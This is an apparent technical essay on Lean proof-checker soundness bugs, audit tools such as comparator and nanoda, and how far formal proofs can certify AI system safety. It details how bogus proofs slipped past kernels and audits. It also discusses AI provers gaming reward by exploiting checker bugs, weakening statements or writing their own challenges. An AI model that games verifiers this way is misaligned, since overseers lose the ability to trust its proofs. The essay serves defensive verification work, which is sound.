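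Mathlib offers some evidence for this. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena checked the whole library with the kernel from Lean 4.35.0, which came after all these repairs, and the library passed. A theorem that had relied on one of the repaired bugs should have failed. The same kernel rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs.

Unlike Mathlib's contributors, an AI system that gets a reward for every accepted proof may try inputs that no honest author would write, and it doesn't need to understand why one of them works.

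### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had helped build the verified CakeML compiler, published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` and no added axioms, so an axiom audit would have found nothing wrong. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

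The error came to light within three days. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from an account published by Lean's developers. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. This settled the matter, because seeing that a proof of `False` is wrong requires no knowledge of the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and it went into release 4.32.2 the same day.

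The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is one whose values all come from a fixed list of constructors, and it is nested if it occurs inside another type in its own definition. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
structure Box (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree 7 → Box Tree 7 → Tree
```

A tree is either a leaf or a node with two boxes, each holding another tree. To handle `Tree`, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which is a copy of `Box` just for trees. The copy keeps the field `value` but loses the label 7, because no field of `Box` mentions the label. Lean's developers call such a parameter a phantom.

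The kernel checked the copy, so it never checked the argument that stood in the label's place. In this example the argument is the number 7, which is harmless. But a program that sends a declaration straight to the kernel could put an ill-typed expression there and use it to prove `False`. Ordinary source code could not do this, because the front end checks the argument before the kernel sees the declaration. The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments too.

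Nanoda did check them, but it had a bug in projections, which take one field out of a structure. A projection term records the name of the structure's type, and the old nanoda did not check that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this separately, and nanoda had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The expression that Lean never inspected in Kumar's file was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, so the file got past both checkers through two unrelated bugs.

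Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesized that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available. If the model had seen the report, publishing a bug in one checker helps an attacker for as long as people run old copies. If it found both bugs itself, updating promptly protects users less.

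Lean (2026), announcing release 4.32.2, warned that the bug could be exploited even against people who used comparator, and urged anyone who must handle malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Lean4Lean also had the bug, because its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel. In late July, therefore, an up-to-date nanoda was the only safe choice among the three established checkers.

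People examined this proof because refuting a famous conjecture is sensational. A bad proof that the payment gate never approves more than $200 would have attracted much less attention, since everyone expects that theorem to be true. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the case on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson wrote that he didn't want to gloat, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

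### Other missing checks

The bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol concerned free variables. To check a statement about every number s, the kernel treats s as a free variable, a temporary name for an arbitrary number. A finished declaration must not contain free variables, because each would stand for an object or assumption that nobody has supplied. Lean checked for this in definitions and theorems but not in `opaque` constants, whose values proofs cannot unfold. Release 4.32.1 fixed the bug by extending the check to these constants (Lean, 2026).

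Several of the other bugs involve the boundary between statements and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof that there is a number below 200 might use 0, and another might use 1. If a term could extract the number from a proof, these two equal proofs would have to give the same number, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids most ways of extracting data from proofs, and to enforce this it must determine which types are statements.

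Lean arranges types in numbered levels, with statements at the bottom, and a level can be an expression that needs simplifying. Before version 4.33.0, the kernel failed to recognise some expressions that can simplify to the bottom level. Lean (2026) lists this fix among twelve kernel changes in that release. The list also includes the two July fixes, which had already come out in point releases, and several extra checks that block no known attack.

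A bug fixed in 4.34.0 was in the same area. When the kernel could not compute far enough to tell whether a type was a statement, it treated the type as data instead of rejecting the term, as it does now. This made it possible to extract a data field from a proof. The developers then found and fixed a second copy of the old check.

Another bug in 4.34.0 came from an attempt to save time. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by the rules of computation, so it grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it put all three in one group and then treated a and c as equal without comparing them.

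This is harmless in mathematics, because a does equal c. But the kernel's test can miss true equalities, so it might not have found a and c equal if it had compared them directly. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons came before it. Selsam's input exploited this to make the kernel build a recursor (the rule for induction and recursion over a type) whose type did not match the way it computed, which led to a proof of `False`. The kernel now stores each result only for the pair it compared. As a second defence, it now also checks the types of the recursors it generates.

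### Faults below the kernel

Selsam's remaining bug was in Lean's runtime. For each object in memory, the runtime counts the references to it and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so with enough references it wrapped around to a lower value, and the runtime could free an object that the kernel still needed. Other data could then take its place, and Selsam's input turned this into a proof of `False`.

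The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, probably because a signed 32-bit counter overflows after about 2.1 billion references, which take up about 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The runtime now keeps an object in memory if its counter overflows.

Comparing the kernel's code with the rules of the logic would not have revealed this, because every check in the kernel was present and correct. Such a comparison would also miss bugs in GMP, the library for big numbers that the kernel uses for its arithmetic shortcuts. Lean 4.34.0 requires GMP 6.3.0 or later because bugs in earlier versions can lead to unsound results in rare cases.

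When de Moura compared GMP with Lean's compiler in 2022, he described GMP as heavily tested and easy to replace. The testing had evidently not caught everything, but anyone who builds Lean can indeed leave GMP out and have Lean use its own code for big numbers. Checking a proof with such a build would be a useful cross-check if the proof depends on very large calculations.

### How independent are the external checkers?

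De Moura's answer to these bugs is to have more checkers. According to the postmortem, checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, because the Collatz file needed a different bug in each of two implementations. Having more checkers also helps reveal bugs before anyone exploits them, since a disagreement between checkers is easy to detect automatically and someone can then work out which one is wrong.

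Lean's small logic makes this strategy practical. In February 2026, Breitner reported in Carneiro's chat thread that the Arena had five checkers, three of them complete. By late November it had 36 entries, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Running several also takes little processor time. The official kernel checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda in 16, and the fastest checker in about one.

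How much protection a second checker gives depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100. If their errors are independent, both checkers accept only one bad proof in 10,000. But if a tenth of each checker's errors come from a misunderstanding that both programmers share, those shared errors alone let through 10 bad proofs in 10,000, and the total is about 11.

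The Arena provides a rough test of whether checkers' errors are independent. Three of its checkers, nanoclo (written in Rust), lazylean (C++) and one in the language Vow, wrongly accept two, three and two of the 97 invalid proofs, respectively. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three would accept at least one of the same invalid proofs would be about 1 in 800. But all three accept the test `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, as do three other entries. This test concerns computation with nested types and the equality of proofs, both of which have also caused problems in the official kernel.

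This comparison is limited. People write tests for the mistakes they expect, so the Arena's invalid proofs are not a random sample, and some of the 36 entries are experiments that nobody should rely on. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean reject every invalid proof in the suite. But errors in different kernels coincide because the hard parts of a logic are hard for everyone, and an attacker will look in those parts first.

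Some of the 36 entries are not independent of each other. The official kernel appears in two versions, and some projects appear twice in different builds. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy of nanoda that skips some comparisons, so agreement between the two would be little evidence of correctness. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean derives directly from the official C++ code and is "not really an independent implementation".

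However, ancestry doesn't fully predict which bugs two checkers share. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug but, according to the Lean 4.34.0 release notes, probably not the bug about types that might be statements. Nanoda had the latter bug, even though it is a separate program in another language. Lean4Lean is written in Lean and runs on Lean's runtime, so it cannot be assumed safe from the counter overflow, which did not affect nanoda. For the bugs of 2026, running both checkers gave more protection than running either alone.

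Two checkers would not protect against a determined search even if their errors were completely independent. If both accept one bad proof in 10,000, an AI system that submits 10,000 different bad proofs has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past both. The system could also look for a bug in each checker separately, and may then be able to exploit both in one file, as happened in the Collatz proof. If each search takes a month, the attack takes about two months plus the work of combining the bugs, far less than the 100 months that the probabilities suggest.

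With a third checker, an attacker must find another bug, and the same proof must be able to exploit all three. Lean's checkers are public, so attackers can test proofs against them in advance, which makes an attack easier. New versions of the checkers help because they can invalidate attacks already prepared.

The Arena makes those updates more useful by turning known mistakes into tests for every checker. A test called `proj-of-stuck-prop` appears to cover the bug that the official kernel and nanoda shared, and both now reject it. In June 2026 the Arena had 49 invalid proofs, about half as many as in November. A checker that rejects them all is free of the mistakes people have thought of so far.

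Checkers can also reject valid proofs. In November, Lean4Lean rejected seven, including two large developments. Such an error wastes time but can't let a false theorem through. Because such errors happen, though, a company whose safety proof passes two checkers and fails a third may be tempted to assume that the third is wrong. Given the Collatz case, someone should find out why the checkers disagree before relying on the proof.

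### Checkers with correctness proofs

Another approach is to prove that a checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of the logic. Unlike a test suite, such a theorem would cover inputs that nobody has thought of.

Carneiro is working towards such a theorem for *Lean4Lean*, using a formal description of Lean's type theory as the standard. The proof is incomplete, but the work has already exposed one soundness bug, which has a fix. Lean4Lean still had the Collatz bug in July 2026, so the finished part of the proof evidently did not guarantee that Lean4Lean handled nested types correctly.

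Verification has gone further in other systems. In the MetaRocq project, researchers described a large part of Rocq's core logic in Rocq itself and proved a checker for it correct, assuming that every computation in the logic terminates. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML and carries out much of the plan that Kumar sketched in 2016. Its correctness proof, checked in HOL4, extends to the machine code.

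Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what any of these proofs can achieve. Suppose someone proved in Lean, using only the standard axioms, that a checker never accepts a proof of `False`. If that checker accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow, Lean would have proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of its strength can do. The same property can be proved of a checker that rejects everything, but such a checker is useless.

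Developers can still prove that a checker follows the rules and leave the consistency of the rules to a separate argument, such as Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory. Or they can add an assumption. Either way, the reader has to accept something that the system cannot prove about itself. For example, MetaRocq assumes termination, which implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, so this assumption cannot be proved within Rocq. Candle's proof relies on an assumption about set theory.

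This limit is a minor concern for safety claims. Lean's developers described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a gap in Lean's theory, and the other 2026 repairs also left the logic unchanged and fixed only code. A complete correctness proof should rule out missing checks like these if its description of the logic is right.

It would not rule out everything that went wrong in the summer of 2026. A theorem about Lean4Lean's source code does not cover an overflowing counter in the runtime or a wrong answer from GMP, because both occur below the level of the source code. Candle's proof extends to much lower levels, but it still depends on a model of the processor and on HOL4. Another checker must also verify the correctness proof itself. A bug in that checker is unlikely to make it accept an honest author's faulty proof by accident, but an AI system that writes such a proof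 could exploit one, so independent checking is still necessary.

### Tools that trust a solver

Many program verifiers have no small kernel to recheck their results. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, which tries to determine whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be true.

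For the payment gate, the verifier would ask whether there are amounts s and a for which s is at most 200 before the request and more than 200 after it:

s ≤ 200, t = (if s + a ≤ 200 then s + a else s), t > 200

Here t is the recorded amount after the request. If Z3 reports that no values satisfy all three conditions, Dafny accepts the gate as meeting its specification. If Z3 is wrong, Dafny has accepted a false theorem, whereas the opposite error would only make a correct program fail verification.

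The trusted base therefore includes both the solver and the translation from program to formula. A modern solver is a large program with many optimisations, and an error in any step that contributes to the answer can make it wrong. Lean also has complicated automation, but its kernel checks the proofs that the automation produces. The usual Dafny workflow has no such check, so a wrong answer from Z3 can make the verification result wrong.

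Running a second solver on the same formula gives some protection, though it raises the same doubts about independence as a second Lean checker. It doesn't help if the translation is wrong. For example, if a bug in the translator dropped the gate's test s + a ≤ 200 and left t = s, the formula would have no solution even if the gate's limit didn't work. Two flawless solvers would both report that there is no solution, and the gate would pass verification.

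A solver can also provide evidence for its answer. Some SMT solvers, such as cvc5, can write out proofs for a separate program to check. `bv_decide` similarly checks a SAT solver's refutation, though it relies on compiled code to do so. Isabelle's Sledgehammer uses external solvers to find which known facts are enough to prove a statement, then reconstructs the proof through Isabelle's own kernel. If a solver makes a mistake, the reconstruction fails and the person writing the proof has to try something else.

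However, reconstruction can fail or take too long even when the solver is right, which is one reason tools like Dafny accept the solver's result without checking it. This is often sensible for routine software, since a solver bug is unlikely to hide a particular programming error. It is less safe when an AI system writes both the program and its annotations and can rerun the verifier until it passes, because the system may then find a formula that Z3 gets wrong.

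## Which checks reveal an enlarged trusted base?

A reviewer needs more than one tool to find most of the problems described so far in a finished Lean proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs lists four checks, from the quickest to the strictest: the editor's check marks, an axiom audit, lean4checker, and comparator with external checkers. The quicker checks are enough when the author is honest. Comparator is for cases where the author may be trying to cheat, and the guide's examples include proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

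### From check marks to comparator

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof. Running `lake build`, which compiles a project from the command line, gives the same assurance if it finishes without errors or warnings. Both checks catch gaps in the theorem's own proof and accidental bugs in tactics, but they miss an unfinished lemma in an imported file. Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also got the check marks. A build can also skip a file that nothing else in the project imports. The Lean community's page for people with a proof to announce, *Did you prove it?*, therefore includes questions about whether the repository compiles and whether the build checks the proof at all.

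The axiom audit, `#print axioms`, covers everything the theorem depends on, so it finds `sorry`, custom axioms and native evaluation wherever they occur. But its output is reliable only if the kernel has checked every theorem in Lean's memory. Code in a Lean file can also change how Lean behaves, including what `#print axioms` outputs, as Niels Voss pointed out in *A better Lean checker*, a chat thread started by Rute (2025). Rute added that people disagreed about whether the command belonged to Lean's trusted base or was just a convenience.

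Lean4checker looks for theorems that the kernel never checked. A Lean file can contain programs that extend Lean, and these can use low-level functions to add a "theorem" to Lean's memory without a kernel check. A bug in how Lean handles imports or parallel processing could have the same effect. Lean saves the results of a build in `.olean` files, and Lean4checker sends the declarations in these files to the kernel, including any that skipped it during the build. Recent versions of Lean include the tool as `leanchecker`, as the package list in openports.pl's *The math/lean port* shows for version 4.35.0.

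Lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, so it repeats any mistake that kernel makes. It also assumes that the `.olean` files have a valid format, which an attacker could exploit. Building the project beforehand is more dangerous, because it runs whatever code the project contains. A determined attacker can use this to take over the computer, and no later check on that computer can then be trusted. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for a set of Lean proofs about error-correcting codes, warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or the project could spoil the verification or destroy files.

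Comparator builds a proof and checks it in separate steps. The reviewer writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the data's format, confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel or an external checker such as nanoda, or both. The exported data contains no executable code, so a malicious tactic can't interfere at this stage.

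Even then, the reviewer must trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself. At least one checker must be free of bugs that the proof exploits, and the challenge must mean what the reviewer thinks it means. Lean's developers apply this standard to their public leaderboard for AI systems, which accepts a solution only if it passes comparator.

### A proof that 1 + 0 = 0

Comparator needs a trusted copy of the statement because the text of a theorem can be misleading. Rute gave this example:

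```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The opening line makes "+" between natural numbers mean multiplication from that point on. The theorem therefore states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. The build, lean4checker and the axiom audit all pass, but Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

The same trick works on the payment gate. An author could redefine "+" so that s + a means s. The text of `step` and `step_le` would not change and the proof would still check, but the gate would never count a payment. Comparator would reject this because "+" has its normal meaning in the challenge file, so the two statements would no longer match.

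A trusted statement also makes it possible to detect a missing theorem. Rute described a bug that was discovered through a proof by a DeepSeek model. The proof used only everyday tactics, including one called `apply?`, but because of the bug Lean never added the theorem to its memory. Lean4checker would have missed the omission, since it rechecks the theorems it finds and has no list of those it should find. SafeVerify, a tool that GasStationManager wrote before comparator existed, gets such a list from a compiled reference file and checks that a compiled submission proves the theorems in it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the leaderboard of the benchmark PutnamBench has used SafeVerify to verify some solutions.

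Lean's guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, though Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. A model can submit a bad proof without intending to exploit a bug. GasStationManager argued in Rute's thread that once a model in training comes across a flaw in the checker, it will keep using the flaw because doing so earns rewards.

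Comparing theorem statements is less informative when the AI writes the program as well as the proof. If the challenge contains `step_le` but leaves the AI to define `step`, a `step` that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem, and the comparison would not reveal that this gate records nothing. GasStationManager considered this the intended behaviour for such tasks, since the theorem's meaning is supposed to depend on the program. Whoever writes the challenge therefore has to state everything the program must do.

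### What each check can detect

The table shows what each tool detects on its own. Comparator is assumed to permit only the standard axioms and to use an external checker as well as Lean's kernel.

| Enlargement | Check marks | Axiom audit | lean4checker | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in a dependency | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Custom axiom | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Native evaluation | No | Yes | Up to 4.28, because it cannot replay the proof; not since 4.29 | Yes |
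| Declaration the kernel never checked | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel bug | No | No | No | Yes, unless the proof gets past every checker used |
| Altered theorem statement | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assumption placed in a hypothesis | No | No | No | Only if the challenge does not contain it |
| Wrong specification | No | No | No | No |

Lean4checker detects less than the axiom audit in three rows and more in one, so it supplements the audit and does not replace it.

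The entry for hypotheses depends on who wrote the challenge. If the company asks for a proof that the gate respects its limit and the AI proves this only under the extra assumption `H`, the statements differ and comparator rejects the proof. If the AI also wrote the challenge, `H` may appear in both files, in which case the statements match and comparator confirms only that the AI proved its own statement.

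### How audits fail in practice

The simplest audit searches the source text for forbidden words, but it misses a lot. In May 2025, Rothgang noticed that Mathlib's automatic tests did not enforce its ban on native evaluation. He proposed and wrote a linter, a program that flags unwanted code. Kyle Miller replied that searching for `native_decide` was not enough, because `decide +native` and `decide (config := { native := true })` do the same thing. He suggested flagging any use of `decide` whose options contain the word "native", though this would wrongly flag `decide -native`, which turns native evaluation off.

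Searching a file for forbidden words misses native evaluation called from another file, however many spellings the search covers. A theorem may use an imported lemma whose proof relies on native evaluation, or a custom tactic that calls it internally, without the forbidden word appearing in the text under review.

Word searches for altered statements have the same weakness. Reservoir also lists a checker that adds such a search to lean4checker and, by default, rejects source files containing phrases such as "local instance" and "local notation". Searching for "local instance" catches Rute's example as written, but the trick also works without the word "local". Banning every use of "instance" would reject a lot of ordinary Lean code.

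Checking the axiom list is more reliable, provided the script compares it with a list of permitted axioms. Suppose a company's script instead rejects any theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler`. In Lean 4.28, the script catches ordinary uses of `native_decide`. Lean 4.29 and later versions give each native axiom its own name, so the script accepts the fake Fermat proof. It also accepts any theorem that depends on `badStep_le`, because that name is not on its list. A script that permits only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` rejects both, and it needed no update when Lean changed the names.

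Some teams will want to permit `bv_decide` but no other native evaluation. A script that accepts any axiom with `_native.bv_decide` in its name can let in unwanted axioms, because a malicious author can add an axiom under any name. It is safer to rerun the tactic in a clean copy of Lean and confirm that it produces the same axiom.

A list of permitted axioms can also be too broad. In January 2026, Hanson (2026) pointed out in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?* that Mathlib's daily check with nanoda permitted `Lean.trustCompiler` as well as the three standard axioms. Chris Bailey, nanoda's developer, explained that two definitions in Lean's core library refer to this axiom. They are `Lean.reduceBool`, which has referred to it since the 2023 repair, and `Lean.reduceNat`. Nanoda checks everything in the export, including these definitions, so the check must permit the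 axiom even if no theorem in Mathlib uses native evaluation.

The exception is harmless in nanoda, which cannot run compiled code and sees the axiom only as a claim that `True` is true. The check would still have caught an ordinary `native_decide` proof, which at the time also needed `Lean.ofReduceBool`. But Robin Arnez posted a derivation of the statement of `Lean.ofReduceBool` in the same thread and included a test of its axioms:

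```lean
/-- info: 'Lean.ofReduceBool'' depends on axioms: [Lean.trustCompiler] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms Lean.ofReduceBool'
```

His derivation works in Lean's official kernel because that kernel ran compiled code to evaluate `Lean.reduceBool`. A native proof checked by that kernel could therefore use only the four axioms on Mathlib's list. A team that copied the list into an audit based on `#print axioms` would have permitted native evaluation without noticing.

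### Automating the audit

Arnez's test also shows how to repeat an audit automatically. The command `#guard_msgs` compares the output of the next command with the text in the comment and reports an error if they differ. If someone later changes a distant lemma so that the theorem depends on another axiom, the next build fails. The paper on game-theoretic commitment used this method to keep its axiom lists fixed.

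Such tests help an honest team catch changes it would otherwise miss, but a malicious author can alter the test or the command behind it. They cover only the theorems for which someone wrote a test. If a theorem uses native evaluation, its test may fail after a harmless edit, because the edit could change the numbers in the generated axiom names.

In Rothgang's thread, Eric Wieser suggested checking the axioms for all of Mathlib in a single pass, which takes less work than auditing each theorem separately because the program traces shared dependencies only once. Miller still thought the linter was useful because it can respond while someone is writing and explain why Mathlib forbids native evaluation. Julian Berman suggested running nanoda, which checks both the proofs and the axioms, and by the following January Mathlib was running it daily.

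AI training needs much faster checks, since a single training step may produce thousands of candidate proofs. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a free cloud service for this purpose from the company Axiom Math. The service's `verify_proof` tool checks a submitted file against a separate file of formal statements. It rejects any declaration that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom other than the standard three, has a type that differs from the formal statement, or is marked `unsafe`.

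The tool does not replay proofs through the kernel, so it lacks lean4checker's protection against declarations that entered Lean's memory without a kernel check. But its median time on 1,000 real requests was under a second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than comparator. Those two tools reload all imports for each request and recheck every declaration.

Xin and colleagues say that this gap is rarely an issue for typical AI-generated proofs, but they warn that a verifier that accepts `sorry` or weakened theorems would teach a model to game the reward. The same reasoning applies to unchecked declarations. The gap may therefore rarely be an issue for current models but become one more often after enough training with this tool.

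One remedy is to use both tools. If comparator takes 99 times as long, running it on 1 per cent of the candidates roughly doubles the total checking time. If one accepted proof in 1,000 exploited the gap, a 1 per cent sample of a million accepted proofs would contain about ten such proofs, enough to alert the developers. A company that intends to rely on a safety claim can run the full check, because speed hardly matters in that case. In Rute's thread, Bailey similarly considered full replay suitable for high-profile results but not for a training loop.

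### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The largest public test of these checks so far came in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known and easily described set, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

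Alpöge released a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". No one could read the whole proof, so confidence in it had to come from the checks.

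Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks the same day. The table gives the results from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Check | Result | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules with Lean 4.33.1 | No errors | Failed proofs |
| Axiom audit of the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms | `sorry`, custom axioms and native evaluation |
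| Comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | Altered definitions in Mathlib |
| `leanchecker` on every module | No rejections | Declarations the kernel never checked |
| nanoda and con-leche on the full exported proof | Both accepted it | Bugs in Lean's kernel |
| Lean4Lean on every module | Accepted | Bugs in Lean's kernel that Lean4Lean does not share |
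| Statement comparison with con-leche | All five theorems match the challenge | Altered statements and added hypotheses |
| Comparator, and Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running | The same problems, by a second route |

The external checkers were essential because Lean 4.33.1 predates version 4.34.0, which repaired three soundness bugs in the kernel and runtime. Acceptance by the official kernel alone would have left room for doubt. Nanoda had shared one of those bugs, so con-leche's result is especially useful. Breitner had only just created con-leche, which has a machine-checked proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

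The checks were also fast enough to be practical. Nanoda checked the entire export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, says con-leche took about three and a quarter minutes. It adds that five modules initially exceeded Lean4Lean's limit on computation steps but passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that had produced the proof. Readers do not have to rely on the agent's report alone, because dozens of other people compiled the library and obtained the same export file.

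That figure comes from a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued on 21 November. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, reproduces the full text. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and gave four reasons: the formal statement is correct, the library compiles, the library's theorem matches that statement, and several checkers accept the exported proof. They took these criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published nine days earlier on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

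The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Sutherland's log still listed that check as running on 22 November. Someone else may have finished it first. The discrepancy matters little to the result, because `leanchecker` had already run every module through the official kernel, and the unfinished check would run the same proofs through the same kernel from a different file format.

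According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had written that he and Claude had formalised the arguments "without assumptions". Two checks support this claim. The axiom audit rules out added axioms, and the comparison with the challenge rules out added hypotheses, since a theorem with an extra hypothesis would have a different statement.

The statement itself was unusually trustworthy because Mathlib already contained a definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Members of the community put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and con-leche. An AI company that wants to verify a new payment gate will not find its safety property already defined in a library. Someone has to write the definition, and its author may be the only person who has read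 it when the proof arrives.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November despite the machine checks. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing reflects these rules and does not point to a fault in the Lean proof.

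An earlier Anthropic project shows why it matters which programs checked a proof. Anthropic's account of its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published about two months before, listed "2 independent external checkers", comparator and nanoda. But comparator runs Lean's own kernel, an external checker, or both, rather than implementing Lean's logic separately, so the two listed checkers may amount to no more than the official kernel and nanoda. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the code and ran checks himself.

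### OpenAI's unchecked catalogue

Most AI-written proofs get far less attention. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 325 of which (45 per cent) came with Lean code. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that OpenAI's catalogue of the formalised results listed its own review status as "unchecked". OpenAI also warned in its notes that some results without formal proofs could have problems.

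By 9 October the count had fallen to 719. Xena reports that three papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error, which would account for the difference. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the blog's recommended tests on the results that do have Lean code. For most readers, "comes with Lean code" was therefore still OpenAI's claim rather than the result of an independent check, though this doesn't suggest that those results are wrong.

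One of the catalogue's formal results is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, under which every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. If Alpöge's proof is correct, OpenAI's statement is therefore true even if its Lean code has a flaw. Confidence in results without a second proof depends entirely on their own checks.

Computing time is unlikely to prevent the rest from being checked, since nanoda checked 17 million lines in less than half an hour. But comparator needs a trusted statement for each theorem. Where Mathlib has no suitable definition, a person who understands the mathematics has to write one, or read the AI's version closely enough to adopt it as the challenge.

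## Does the proved statement describe the deployed AI system?

A tool such as comparator can confirm that an AI system proved exactly the statement its reviewers wrote down. The reviewers still have to judge whether that statement describes the system they are about to run, and whether a system that fits the description would be safe in the sense they care about.

### Two ways to overspend with a correct proof

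Suppose the company with the payment gate opens a British account and sets a limit of £200. The gate counts in pence to avoid fractions, so an engineer changes the 200 in `step` to 20,000, and the proof works as before. But the payment service sends amounts in pounds. When the agent asks to pay £150, the gate receives the number 150 and records £1.50. It approves 133 such payments before it refuses one, and by then the agent has spent £19,950. The gate's total is 19,950 pence, which is below the limit, so the theorem was true throughout.

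Engineers have ways to narrow this gap between the specification and the running code. If pounds and pence had different types, Lean would reject any program that mixed them up. But this protection doesn't extend outside the program, because the payment service sends a number over the network without its unit. A test payment of £1 would reveal the mistake if someone then checked the gate's total.

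Now suppose the units are right and the code has no errors, but the agent also has a login for the company's cloud provider. It rents servers for £5,000, which the provider will bill at the end of the month. The gate never receives a request, so s stays at 0 and the theorem is still true. The code does exactly what the specification requires, but the specification covers only payments that reach the gate, and the company wanted to limit everything the agent can spend. Testing the gate more thoroughly would not help. Someone has to list every way the agent can spend money, including the cloud account.

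Proof can shrink the first gap. For example, the seL4 team extended its guarantee from C code to machine code on some processors. The second gap is harder to shrink this way, because a proof about the cloud account would have to start from a formal statement that includes the account.

### The hope behind Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for closing both gaps is the Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The programme aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, each built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

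For the payment gate, the world model would include the bank, its fees and every account through which the agent can spend. The specification might require that the agent have at most a one-in-a-million chance of costing the company more than £200. The verifier would then also check the cloud account, provided that someone had included it in the world model.

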